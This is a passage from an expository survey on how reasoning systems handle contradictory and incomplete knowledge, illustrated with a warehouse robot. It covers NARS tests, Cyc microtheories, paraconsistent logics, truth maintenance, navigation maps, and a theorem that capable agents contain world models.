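Most published tests use OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version built for practical use. *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) describes ONA as able to react instantly or plan ahead, depending on how much time it has.

*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnusson, 2023) tests ONA against tabular Q-learning, a basic method that learns a value for each action in each situation. The researchers used seven small control tasks and ran each program ten times for 100,000 steps. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi and steering a bird between pipes. ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake, including in slippery versions where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The researchers used one set of Q-learning parameters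 for all seven tasks, and they acknowledge that adjusting these might have improved its results on the frozen lake tasks.

Another experiment posed a problem similar to the changed corridor. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) trained five programs to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then reversed the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right, and later restored them. Every program, including ONA, did much worse right after the reversal.

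In their abstract, Eberding and colleagues credit only ONA with returning to its original level once the controls were back to normal. In the discussion, however, they report that two of the other programs, a Q-learner and a related neural network, reached the target faster after each switch. They also ran ONA only five times, compared with thirty for most of the others, because they said it behaves deterministically. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that NARS is unusually good at keeping old knowledge.

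ONA did better when given a signal showing whether the controls were reversed, which suggests that it helps to keep evidence from different circumstances apart. Eberding and colleagues describe a system, AERA, designed to do this without a signal. If a model that has worked well suddenly fails, AERA treats this as a change of context, sets the model aside, and reloads it if the old context returns. For the robot, this would mean keeping both the 0.90 and the 0.20 and working out which one applies today.

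The most recent test is about reasoning in language. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) built 1,000 problems, each with premises and a claim to label true, false or uncertain. The hardest need six to nine steps. Gabriel and Wang translated each problem into NARS's formal language, ran ONA for 20 cycles and then queried it about the claim. They counted a frequency of at least 0.50 as "true", one of at most 0.05 as "false", and anything else, including no answer, as "uncertain".

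Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems that ONA labelled correctly, so its perfect record on the set does not measure its accuracy. ONA could also pass a problem whose correct label is "uncertain" by failing to reach any conclusion. The problem generator uses formal checks to keep the problems logically coherent, so they do not test ONA's ability to cope with contradictory premises, which Wang claims it has.

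These results are a long way from general competence. In the control tasks, the researchers had already reduced the world to a short list of situations and actions. For the pole, they divided each of the four quantities ONA observed into four ranges. A general system would have to find useful categories for itself among far more possibilities. The theory is also still changing. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* identifies a paradox in how NARS reasons about goals and proposes an extension to deal with it. Wang lists applied projects including collision warnings for drivers, with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the detection of unusual events in city data, with Cisco. Both combined NARS with other AI techniques.

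## Ways to keep a contradiction from spreading

NARS can pool two conflicting beliefs because it stores how much evidence supports each. The warehouse robot's map and maintenance log contain only the statements "corridor B is open" and "corridor B is not open", with no measure of the evidence for them. A classical reasoner can use explosion to derive from these statements that an uninspected ramp is safe.

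A designer can block this derivation in several ways. The robot could keep the map and the log in separate contexts, so it never uses them together. It could reason with a logic that doesn't allow one of the steps. Or it could withdraw one of the records as soon as it notices the conflict.

### Cyc's microtheories

Cyc is a project, begun in 1984, to give a computer common sense by having people write it down as facts and rules. For five years, everything the staff wrote went into a single body of statements. Lenat, who led the project, recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998) that fitting each new fact into the same flat "world" became harder and harder. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, his team divided it into hundreds of contexts, also called microtheories. Yuret's *Microtheories* (1997) describes a microtheory as an internally consistent collection of facts about one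 domain. Two microtheories can contradict each other, as everyday physics and textbook physics do.

Another reason for the change was that writing every assumption into every rule would take far too long. Lenat gives the example "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella." This rule assumes that the person has an umbrella and a free hand and is about to go outdoors, and that the wind is weaker than a hurricane. Lenat lists more than twenty such conditions and expects that there are others nobody has thought of. Each Cyc context therefore has a set of assumptions that apply to everything in it.

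Contexts also make checking for contradictions much faster. A truth table for Cherniak's 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10^41 rows. If the propositions fall into six contexts of 23, and no statement connects one context with another, six tables with a total of about 50 million rows are enough, and a computer can work through those in seconds. This reduction depends on never checking whether the contexts agree with one another.

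The robot could keep the map's statements in one context, along with the assumption that the map is up to date, and the log's statements in another, along with the assumption that the log is correct. Neither context would contain a contradiction. But the route planner needs information from both, and if it simply copies the statements from each, the contradiction comes back.

Lenat calls moving a statement between contexts "lifting". The safe way to do it is to attach the old context's assumptions as a condition. His example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. A newspaper editorial could say that there is a UFO behind the comet if the cult's beliefs are right, but it would not state this as a fact. The robot's planner would similarly receive "if the map is up to date, corridor B is open" and "if the log is correct, corridor B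 is not open". Both statements can be true, and together they imply that the map is out of date or the log is wrong, though the planner still has to find out which.

Lenat reports that this worked badly at first because lifting took so much computation that Cyc allowed only trivial cases of it. The staff could do so little with a context's assumptions that they rarely wrote them down. Cyc also missed conclusions whose premises were in different contexts. If the robot's log contains "the ramp is closed" and its map contains "if the ramp is closed, corridor B is the only way to the hall", a planner that cannot import both will never conclude that corridor B is the only way.

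The staff also had to choose a context for every new statement. A wrong choice led to wrong answers that took a long time to trace, and people who ignored the mechanism produced a few enormous contexts. Contexts that large bring back the problems of the flat world, but very small ones require constant lifting of statements from one context to another.

By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed replacing named contexts with regions in a space of twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and level of detail. He expected this to make lifting more efficient and to help people decide where a statement belongs. The change would also remove some contradictions. If the map describes the warehouse in January and the log describes it in March, both can be correct.

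Copeland doubts that divisions inside a knowledge base can contain a contradiction. He quotes Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who had compared a large knowledge base to "independently supported buttes", so that a tremor in one would leave the rest standing. "This looks like quicksand to me," he replies, because Cyc is a single system and the results of reasoning in one butte are available in all the others. Lenat and Feigenbaum had themselves praised the usefulness of far-flung knowledge, so Copeland sees no reason why the damage should stay in one place. Within the affected area, Cyc would answer yes to any question, and he asks readers to imagine such a system controlling missiles.

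He is right about any system that copies statements freely between its parts. Lifting with conditions avoids the problem for the robot, because the planner never receives the bare statements "open" and "not open". But it works only if someone has written down the assumption that the map is up to date, and Lenat reports that Cyc's staff hardly ever wrote down such assumptions.

### Fragmentation in human minds

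Some philosophers think that human beliefs are divided in a similar way, though nobody designed them to be. In his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis describes once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His explanation was that his beliefs were in fragments, that different fragments guided him in different situations, and that he never used all three beliefs at once. When he noticed the conflict, he changed his mind about the directions.

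On Lewis's account, a person believes what follows from each fragment, but not necessarily what follows from several fragments combined. This stops the derivation about the ramp, because the map's fragment implies "corridor B is open or the ramp is safe", but the statement that would rule out "corridor B is open" is in the log's fragment. The robot can still use all of classical logic within each fragment.

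Robert Stalnaker treats a belief state as part of what explains how someone is disposed to act, and one person may be disposed to act on different belief states, or fragments, in different circumstances. Separate states also help to explain why people can learn from deduction. A proof can bring together information from different states, but people could learn nothing new from it if all their beliefs were in a single state that contained every consequence.

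Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe an agent by a table that lists what information it can use for each purpose. One of their examples is a person who cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt", but who agrees immediately when asked whether "dreamt" is one. The person can use the information to answer the second question but not the first. The robot's language front end, which agreed both that corridor B was open and that it was shut, could be described by such a table. It might use the map when a question contains the word "open" and the log when it contains the word "shut".

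However, this account does not predict which fragment will be active next, because it fits either outcome equally well. If the robot drives into corridor B, an observer can explain that it used the map's fragment, and if it takes the ramp, that it used the log's. A supervisor could fill in the table by testing the robot, but this would not settle what happens when someone first asks whether corridor B is "passable".

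Yuret raises the same question about Cyc, asking how the system can select the right microtheory for a given query. People seem to do this easily, since someone answering a physics question is not distracted by the names of football players. But nobody has turned this ability into a general rule. An engineer can at least give the robot a simple rule, such as always using the log for corridors, and then predict which source it will use. If the system's contexts emerge from training, the engineer would have to discover the rule.

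Fragmentation tolerates contradictions between contexts but still requires consistency within each one. It leaves the agent open to the losses in the Dutch book argument, because a bookie who knows which wording activates which fragment can bet against both. It also prevents useful combinations of beliefs along with harmful ones. Lewis wasn't satisfied with his three beliefs about Princeton, and he corrected them when he could.

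### Four values instead of two

In 1977, the logician Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that receives information from several sources, any of which might be wrong. For each statement, the computer records separately whether any source has affirmed it and whether any has denied it. Each statement therefore has one of four values: true (only affirmed), false (only denied), both or neither.

Goertzel (2021), in *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation*, writes these values as pairs of numbers. The first is 1 if there is support for the statement, and the second is 1 if there is support against it. True is (1, 0), false is (0, 1), both is (1, 1) and neither is (0, 0). The rules for combining statements are as follows:

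- "Not A" swaps A's two numbers.
- "A and B" has support if both parts do, and has support against it if either part does.
- "A or B" has support if either part does, and has support against it only if both parts do.

The computer accepts a statement if its first number is 1, whatever the second number is. The robot's records then give these values:

| Statement | Value | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
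| Corridor B is open | (1, 1), both | Yes |
| Corridor B is not open | (1, 1), both | Yes |
| Corridor B is open and corridor B is not open | (1, 1), both | Yes |
| The ramp is safe | (0, 0), neither | No |
| Corridor B is open or the ramp is safe | (1, 0), true | Yes |

Explosion fails because the robot accepts a contradiction about the corridor without accepting that the ramp is safe. The table also shows that the invalid step is disjunctive syllogism, the classical rule that infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P". The robot accepts "corridor B is open or the ramp is safe" and "corridor B is not open", but it does not accept "the ramp is safe", so the rule is invalid in Belnap's logic. The robot accepted the "or" statement only because of the map's claim that the corridor is open. The log contradicts that claim but provides no support for the claim that the ramp is safe.

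The rule also fails when the information is consistent. If a pallet is on shelf 40 or shelf 41, and it is not on shelf 40, any warehouse worker would conclude that it is on shelf 41. A robot limited to Belnap's rules can conclude only that the pallet is on shelf 41 or that the robot's information about shelf 40 is contradictory. Copeland thinks this is a general problem. He says that logics without explosion typically lose either disjunctive syllogism or the ability to chain implications together, and that what remains may be "intolerably weak".

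The robot can recover many of the lost inferences by looking up the value it has stored for shelf 40. If that value is plain false, the robot can go to shelf 41. Belnap's logic cannot express "false and not also true", so the robot has to make this check outside the logic. It must also withdraw its conclusion if another source later reports the pallet on shelf 40. Diderik Batens and other logicians have developed systems that work roughly this way, using classical steps by default and giving them up where they would rely on a contradiction.

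In classical logic, "if the ramp is wet, the ramp is closed" is equivalent to "the ramp is not wet or the ramp is closed". Getting from "wet" to "closed" then takes disjunctive syllogism, so a robot that has given up that inference could not apply its own safety rules. Anna Patterson's logic, which Goertzel uses, avoids this problem with a separate implication. If the robot accepts both the rule and "the ramp is wet", it can accept "the ramp is closed".

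With Belnap's method, the robot doesn't have to assign statements to contexts or decide which source is right. The method also handles a partial model, because the robot can distinguish a question on which its sources disagree from one on which they have no information. But the value "both" doesn't help the robot choose a route. The robot still needs a policy for corridors with contradictory reports, such as avoiding them until someone has checked.

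This is the most tolerant of the methods, since the robot accepts a contradiction and goes on reasoning with it. But its records of what each source contains are consistent, because the map can show the corridor as open while the log lists it as closed. If the robot had recorded both that the map shows the corridor as open and that it doesn't, the four values would not help, because the first number in a pair cannot be both 1 and 0. Belnap's method is similar in this respect to Yuret's suggestion for Cyc, which is to store every entry along with who typed it and when, and to answer a query with all the conflicting entries and their sources.

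Goldin and Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, make the stronger claim that any logic for systems that interact with the world has to be paraconsistent. A car that drives itself home cannot compute its whole route in advance, because it has to respond to wind, pedestrians and other drivers. As it learns more, it may have to take back earlier conclusions, and the same evidence may support incompatible explanations. This is a good reason to let a system withdraw conclusions, but a weaker reason to let it accept two contradictory ones together, since a car can replace one belief with another or treat two explanations as rival possibilities.

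### From four values to degrees of support

Belnap's four values do not distinguish one careless entry from a hundred careful ones. Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the OpenCog AGI project, deals with this by breaking experience down into many small situations and averaging over them. Each situation contains at most one observation for a statement and at most one against it, so it gives one of the four values.

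For example, the robot might check its records about corridor B at the start of each of 20 shifts. On 9 shifts it finds only evidence for "open", on 3 only evidence against it, on 2 both, and on 6 neither. It therefore has evidence for the statement on 11 shifts and against it on 5. Averaging the pairs gives (11/20, 5/20), or (0.55, 0.25). The two numbers don't have to sum to 1, because the robot finds no evidence on some shifts and evidence on both sides on others.

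Goertzel then converts the pair into strength and confidence, the two numbers that OpenCog's probabilistic logic uses. His formulas are the same as those NARS uses for frequency and confidence. With 11 observations for the statement and 5 against it, the strength is 11/16, or 0.69, and the confidence is 16/17, or 0.94, if the constant k is again 1. Goertzel reached these formulas from a logic that tolerates contradictions, while Wang started from the shortage of evidence and time.

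The averages leave out whether sources disagreed on the same shift, which the four values recorded. The first robot's sources did so twice. Another robot might find only evidence for "open" on 11 shifts, only evidence against it on 5 and none on the remaining 4. It would have the same strength and confidence as the first robot, though its sources never disagreed on the same shift. The difference matters to an engineer because disagreement on the same shift points to a faulty source, while disagreement between shifts may just mean that the corridor opens and closes. Goertzel notes a related danger when an agent combines two statements. Their positive evidence may look independent, and so may their negative evidence, even though the full four-valued judgements are closely linked.

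Averaging also makes a contradiction look like ordinary uncertainty. "Corridor B is open" has a strength of 0.69 and "corridor B is not open" has a strength of 0.31, which sum to 1 like coherent credences. The conflict remains visible in the counts of evidence for and against, but a planner that uses only the strengths will never detect it.

### Withdrawing what has lost its support

A robot can also treat a contradiction as a fault and repair it. But by the time it notices the conflict, it may have drawn many conclusions from the mistaken record. If it deletes "corridor B is open" but keeps "the pallet will arrive by ten", which it worked out from the shorter route through B, its plans still assume the corridor is open.

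Doyle addressed this in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977), and more fully in 1979, by having a program record a justification for each of its beliefs. Some beliefs are assumptions the program has decided to treat as true, and others are conclusions with recorded reasons. When the robot withdraws the assumption that corridor B is open, the truth maintenance system also withdraws every conclusion that depended only on it. The conclusion that the pallet can arrive by ten stays if the pallet could also get there in time over the ramp, because that route gives it a second justification.

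The same records help the program find the source of a conflict. Suppose the robot first chose corridor B and then made ten unrelated yes-or-no choices about where to put things. A program that undid its latest choices first could try up to 1,024 combinations before it reconsidered the corridor. Doyle's method, dependency-directed backtracking, follows the justifications back to the assumptions that produced the conflict, without revisiting the unrelated choices.

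The justifications show which assumptions conflict, but not which of them is false. According to Copeland, Cyc first looked for a premise that its staff had marked as less reliable. If that failed, it compared the two lines of reasoning by criteria such as which was shorter. Copeland objects that short arguments are not more likely to have true conclusions. For example, a two-step argument from a statement and its negation can prove that the world ended ten minutes ago.

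Copeland thought that if none of the criteria settled the conflict, Cyc could shut down and wait for a person, stop using every statement involved, or carry on despite the risk of error. A robot that stopped using both its map entry and its log entry would have a consistent but more partial model, and would have to send someone to look at the corridor.

An audit trail of this kind also helps the people who supervise a system. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, count it among the advantages of systems like Cyc over large language models, because a person can check every step of an argument and the source of each piece of knowledge. They expect a trustworthy general AI to need both approaches.

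Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, studied agents that have to act while maintaining their beliefs. These agents divide a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones. One kind of agent flew simulated military aircraft. To choose a tactic, it counted the enemy and friendly planes, and went on the defensive if there were more enemies. If an enemy plane then fled, the count was out of date. Because the agent had to remember and update the count as it went along, it stored the count as an assumption with no recorded reasons, so an ordinary truth maintenance system did not correct it. The agent could therefore continue a defensive attack that its own knowledge no longer supported.

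Designers had dealt with such cases by writing extra rules for each situation in which an assumption should be dropped. Wray and Laird found this laborious and unreliable, because nobody could foresee every case. Researchers at the University of Michigan tried recording the reasons for every assumption separately, but in a flight simulator this at least doubled the running time, and the records took up more and more memory. Wray and Laird's method is cruder. For each subtask, the agent keeps a single list of everything outside the subtask that its assumptions depend on. When anything on the list changes, the agent abandons the subtask and all its assumptions, then starts it again if it is still needed.

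They compared agents that used this method with existing agents on two problems, building towers of blocks and flying a patrol with a lead pilot and a wing pilot. The agents date from around 2000, so the times are useful only for comparison.

| Measure | Existing agents | Agents that abandon outdated subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks: number of rules | 188 | 175 |
| Blocks: average decisions per tower | 87 | 141 |
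| Blocks: average processor time | 413 ms | 392 ms |
| Patrol: number of rules | 591 | 539 |
| Lead pilot: average processor time | 1,683 ms | 1,030 ms |
| Wing pilot: average processor time | 12,576 ms | 2,175 ms |
| Patrol: average delay before firing a missile | 0.27 s | 0.95 s |

The new agents needed fewer rules and less processor time, even though the blocks agent made many more decisions because it kept restarting subtasks. Most of the wing pilot's improvement came from a separate change in where the agent stored its steering commands, which stopped it from issuing the same command twice. Converting the patrol agents also required changing about 40 percent of the original rules. The method directly slowed the missile launch because the agent kept interrupting its preparations as the situation changed. Wray and Laird report that these interruptions made its aim more accurate and that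 the delay let no enemy planes escape.

Some of the older agents depended on inconsistency. When a subtask kept running after the reasons for it had disappeared, the mismatch triggered rules that cleaned up after the subtask. Once the agents no longer had such mismatches, Wray and Laird had to rewrite those rules. Removing contradictions from a working system may therefore break parts that rely on them.

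Wray and Laird's method also has to make exceptions. An agent that is about to fire a missile may need to finish without interruption, so they let it copy the relevant facts into its permanent memory and work from the copy, which later changes do not affect. The warehouse robot might do the same while it lifts a heavy pallet onto a high shelf, because stopping halfway would be worse than acting on a model that might already be out of date.

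How readily an agent should abandon its plans depends on how fast its world changes. Wray and Laird cite a 1991 study by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, who found that agents that never reconsidered their plans did better in stable environments, and agents that always reconsidered did better in rapidly changing ones.

Of the methods so far, repair tolerates contradiction the least, but it restores less consistency than it may seem to. Wray and Laird's method guarantees that an assumption in a subtask does not outlast the outside facts it was based on, but it does not check those facts against one another. Assumptions within a single subtask can still conflict unless the designer has written rules to prevent it, and agents often treat sensor readings as beyond question. If the robot treated its map and its log this way, it would keep both and count every conclusion it drew from either as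 properly supported.

The method also removes more than it has to. Finding the smallest change that would make a set of beliefs consistent can be harder than deduction itself, so Wray and Laird accept that an agent will sometimes discard sound conclusions and have to replace them. This is sensible when the conclusions are easy to work out again, but a robot that had spent an hour scanning shelves would lose much more if its results were discarded.

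### An inconsistent memory that joins consistent parts

The methods can be combined, as in Cyc, which used both contexts and truth maintenance. In *Paraconsistent Interzones*, Goertzel proposes another combination for Hyperon, the newer version of OpenCog. Hyperon has subsystems for logical reasoning, for learning procedures and for recognising patterns in what it perceives, which all share a memory called the Atomspace. Goertzel suggests that each subsystem could be consistent by its own standards while the Atomspace contains contradictions between the subsystems.

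His reason for keeping the subsystems consistent is that it saves work. A reasoner that settles a yes-or-no question can discard every possibility that depends on the other answer. If the robot's route planner decides whether each of ten corridors is open or closed, it has one warehouse layout to plan for. If it leaves all ten undecided, it may have to consider 1,024 layouts.

Goertzel lets the shared memory be inconsistent because the subsystems will develop at different speeds and in different directions. Forcing them to agree at every moment would use up resources and hold back experiments. He also rejects sealing each subsystem off from the others and having a controller choose between them, because the subsystems could not then share what they have learned.

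In the warehouse, the planner might store "corridor B is open" in the shared memory while the camera system stores "there is a barrier across corridor B". Both entries can stay, but when the planner next reads from the shared memory, it needs a rule for turning them into something it can use. One rule that Goertzel mentions, the Rule of Choice, keeps whichever side has more evidence and drops the other, so ten observations for a statement and six against it become ten for and none against.

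This rule is fast but unstable. The planner treats the corridor as open with ten observations for "open" and nine against, but as closed if the counts are nine and ten, and it gets no sign of disagreement in either case. Goertzel mentions milder versions that shrink the minority evidence without removing it. NARS, by comparison, would give these two cases frequencies of 0.53 and 0.47, which would show that the evidence was nearly balanced.

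The proposal is speculative, and Goertzel leaves a rigorous version for later. It most needs an account of how contradictions may spread. He says that a paraconsistent space should allow them only within limits, but Copeland's objection to Cyc applies to any memory that several reasoners share. If a subsystem that uses classical logic reads both "open" and "not open" as plain facts, it can prove anything and write the results back for the others to use. The memory's tolerance of contradictions does not protect such a subsystem, so the protection has to come from the rule that governs what each subsystem reads. For the robot, that rule must determine, before the robot moves, whether the planner receives the map's entry, the evidence of the barrier or a warning that they disagree.

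## How much of the world a model can leave out

A rule for reading conflicting entries does not help the robot when its memory contains no entry at all. Its records might list which corridors are open but include nothing about the ramp, the goods lift or the forklift drivers' habits. Whether such a partial model is good enough depends on the robot's task.

### Looking instead of storing

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks described robots that work with very little stored knowledge, because the world can serve as its own best model. He divided a robot's control system into activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensors and motors, rather than into units that pass descriptions of the world to one another. One activity might steer away from obstacles while another follows a wall. He reported that mobile robots built this way operated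 without supervision in ordinary offices.

Brooks objected mainly to the kind of model he said traditional AI expected, an objective model of separate entities, tracked over time, that correspond one-to-one with things in the world. A later retrospective with the same title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes this description and his remark that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all.

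If the warehouse robot followed this approach, it could ignore both its map and its log, drive to corridor B and look. What it saw there would be up to date, but it would waste a trip if the corridor were closed, and it would learn nothing about the ramp at the other end of the building. It also couldn't see the result of an action before taking it. To find out whether a stack of boxes would fall when it braked hard, it would need either to predict the result with a model or to brake and risk dropping the boxes.

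### Maps without a single frame

A robot that does keep a map can still leave a lot out of it. Many mapping programs give every place a position in one coordinate frame, so correcting small errors takes a lot of computation. Suppose the robot drives around a square block of shelves with sides of 50 metres, and measures each right-angled turn as 91 degrees. It calculates that it has finished 2.4 metres from where it started. When its camera recognises the starting point, the program has to spread this error over every position in the loop, which takes longer for longer loops.

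Sibley, Mei and colleagues (2010), in *Vast-scale Outdoor Navigation Using Adaptive Relative Bundle Adjustment*, avoid the problem by giving up a single coordinate frame. Bundle adjustment estimates the camera and landmark positions that best fit a series of images. In their relative version, the program stores each camera position relative to a neighbouring one, and each landmark relative to one camera position. When it recognises an earlier place, it adds a link and adjusts only a small part of the map. In their experiments, the time this took did not grow with the size of the loop the camera had travelled.

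A test of the method on about 850,000 images produced a map covering 142 km of southern England. One journey between Oxford and London included travel by bicycle, train, subway, lift, rickshaw, punt and Ferris wheel. A camera inside a subway train cannot measure how far the train has moved, so a program that uses a single coordinate frame for the whole map makes errors. The relative map links the places before and after the ride. It was still useful for navigation, because the program could match a photograph of the London Eye from the web to the map and find the shortest route there by time or distance.

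The relative map does not directly show where places lie overall. If the warehouse robot stored its square loop this way, the position it calculated for the last corner would differ by 2.4 metres depending on which direction it followed round the loop. It might also fail to notice that two shelves at opposite ends of a long route stand back to back. Sibley and colleagues accept that converting a relative map to a single frame is difficult, and would leave this to other computers that do not have to work in real time.

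### A maze that no flat map fits

People may store places in a similar way. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) had people wear headsets and walk through a virtual hedge maze with a home point and eight objects. Nineteen people walked through an ordinary maze, and another 20 walked through a version with two "wormholes", places in the corridors where the software rotated the maze by 90 degrees around the walker and moved the walker 6 or 10 metres within it. The views on either side matched, so the walker saw no break. No flat map can show all the paths in such a maze without making some of them cross.

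Everyone explored the maze for eight minutes, then practised walking from home to each object along paths without wormholes. These walks gave them enough information to place all the objects on a flat map. In the test, about half of each group walked from one object to another through the corridors. For the rest, the maze disappeared when they reached the first object, and they had to walk straight towards where they remembered the second. People using a flat map based on the practice walks should have headed for the object's physical position, while those adding up the lengths and turns of a remembered path through a wormhole should have missed it by about 45 degrees.

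| Measure | Ordinary maze | Maze with wormholes |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials needed per object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Test walks that took the wormhole route, or the matching corridors | 28% | 84% |
| Average length of route | 12.27 m | 6.36 m |
| Average error of shortcuts near wormholes | 4° | 37° |

The wormholes made the maze no harder to learn, and people used them to save distance. None of the 20 participants reported noticing anything odd. Thirteen other people had failed the training and left the experiment, so these results describe fairly good navigators. Even so, the direction of each person's shortcuts typically varied by nearly 30 degrees in both mazes.

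In a second experiment, 11 people took shortcuts in the wormhole maze to three neighbouring objects. In 66 percent of cases, they walked as if two of the objects had changed places. Only one person reported any "wrinkles" in the maze.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people learn a labelled graph, a network of paths with rough lengths and angles but no common coordinate frame. When someone walks through a wormhole and recognises the cactus, they start tracking their position again from there. They never compare the cactus's new position with its old one, so they do not discover the conflict.

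Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, propose instead that people fit the labelled graph onto a flat map, which distorts the map. This map cannot represent the wormhole maze correctly, but in their comparison it predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did. Warren and colleagues had argued against distorted maps because people placed the same object in two widely separated positions, depending on where they started. A labelled graph can also be hard to tell from a map because, as *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes, someone using a graph with accurate enough lengths and angles could point to distant objects as well as someone with a map.

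The experiment is better evidence about what people need to know to find their way than about how their brains store places. People found short routes without a consistent flat map of the maze, and a flat map of the objects' physical positions would not have shown them the wormhole routes. The path lengths and angles they learned could all be true of a maze with wormholes, and conflict only with the assumption that the maze was an ordinary one. People apparently made that assumption, because they drew flat maps with no crossed paths when asked to sketch the maze.

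### What long tasks require

Richens and colleagues proved a limit on how much a capable agent can leave out of its world model. Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and the probabilities of what follows an action in a given state don't change over time. It assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the full current state at every step and does not choose at random.

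The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as "go to the dock, then load a pallet, then reach the hall". A goal can include alternatives, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest alternative. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

The proof shows how to recover a transition probability from the agent's choices. Suppose an engineer wants to know p, the probability that the robot reaches the hall when it enters corridor B. The engineer offers a goal with two alternatives:

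- Flash the left light, then try the corridor ten times and get through at most k times.
- Flash the right light, then try the corridor ten times and get through more than k times.

When k is small, the second alternative is more likely to succeed, so a competent robot flashes its right light. The engineer raises k by one at a time until the robot flashes its left light. If p is 0.7 and the robot chooses perfectly, this happens at k = 7, because the chance of getting through at most six times is 0.35 and the chance of getting through at most seven times is 0.62. The engineer then estimates p by subtracting a half from k and dividing by the number of tries, which gives 0.65. With 100 tries, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The engineer only needs to see which light the robot flashes, so the robot never has to make the trips.

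A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount. The theorem guarantees that

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each try adds two steps to the goal, so ten tries need a depth of 21. For p = 0.7, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
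| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The depth of the goals therefore matters a great deal. If a robot succeeds even a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with thousands of steps, its policy must contain accurate information about the corridor.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. However, these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. It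 doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model will acquire one.

The good-regulator theorem of 1970 supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic. A controller that always takes the same action could satisfy the theorem without predicting anything.

### What the theorem lets an agent leave out

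An agent that pursues only immediate results may need no transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, nobody can work out even a rough range for these probabilities from its choices. To choose between corridor B and the ramp for a single step, the robot only needs to know which is more likely to work, not whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

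Agents can also miss rare events. Suppose that driving past a certain shelf knocks it over once in 1,000 trips. At a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.003, three times the accident's actual probability. A robot could meet this standard while treating the accident as impossible. The theorem weighs errors by how they affect success at the given goals, so it does not require greater accuracy about accidents that are rare but very harmful.

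An agent sometimes doesn't need to know about causes, too. If the lights in corridor B are off whenever the corridor is closed, the robot can plan well without knowing whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an agent that must adapt to changed environments, which needs some causal knowledge. If somebody repairs the lights, the robot has to know whether the repair will open the corridor.

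The theorem therefore requires an accurate model only of what matters to the agent's goals. The recovered model covers every transition only because the agent is competent at such a wide range of goals. For any one transition, the proof uses a small family of either-or goals. If the robot handles those goals well for corridor B but fails at everything involving the goods lift, the engineer can recover the probabilities for the corridor and may learn nothing about the lift. The theorem also takes the list of possible states as given, so if that list leaves out the temperature of the warehouse, the recovered model will leave it out too.

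Two papers relax several of the theorem's assumptions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that if an agent does well across a fixed distribution of tasks, its policy contains a partial world model with a bounded error. A warehouse robot, which has a particular job, is closer to this case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state, and does not require them to be as general. An agent that randomises its actions must therefore still learn about its environment.

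*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task or environment they are in. Such an agent has to work this out from its own experience, so its memory must contain the information about the world. For example, a robot that does not know which of two warehouses it is in needs to remember enough of its trips to tell the warehouses apart.

These results count against the strongest reading of Brooks, that a robot could become generally capable without any model. Richens and colleagues give the agent the complete current state, which is more than any robot can observe, and the agent still needs information about what its actions will lead to. But a network of Brooks's parallel activities could contain that information without a central description of the world. The theorem shows that the information must be in the policy, but not that the agent plans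 with it or that it takes the form of statements.

### Acting when every hypothesis leaves something out

If an agent is too small to hold a true description of its whole world, like the robot with too few bits of memory, the standard guarantees about Bayesian learning may not apply. The agent may also have no good reason to choose one set of credences over another. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys theories of beliefs that no single probability distribution can express. Economists call this ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty.

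One solution is a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when the evidence doesn't single one out. Suppose the robot's evidence only narrows the probability that corridor B is open to between 0.3 and 0.8. The corridor is worth 10 points if it is open and nothing if it is closed, while the ramp is slow but always worth 4.

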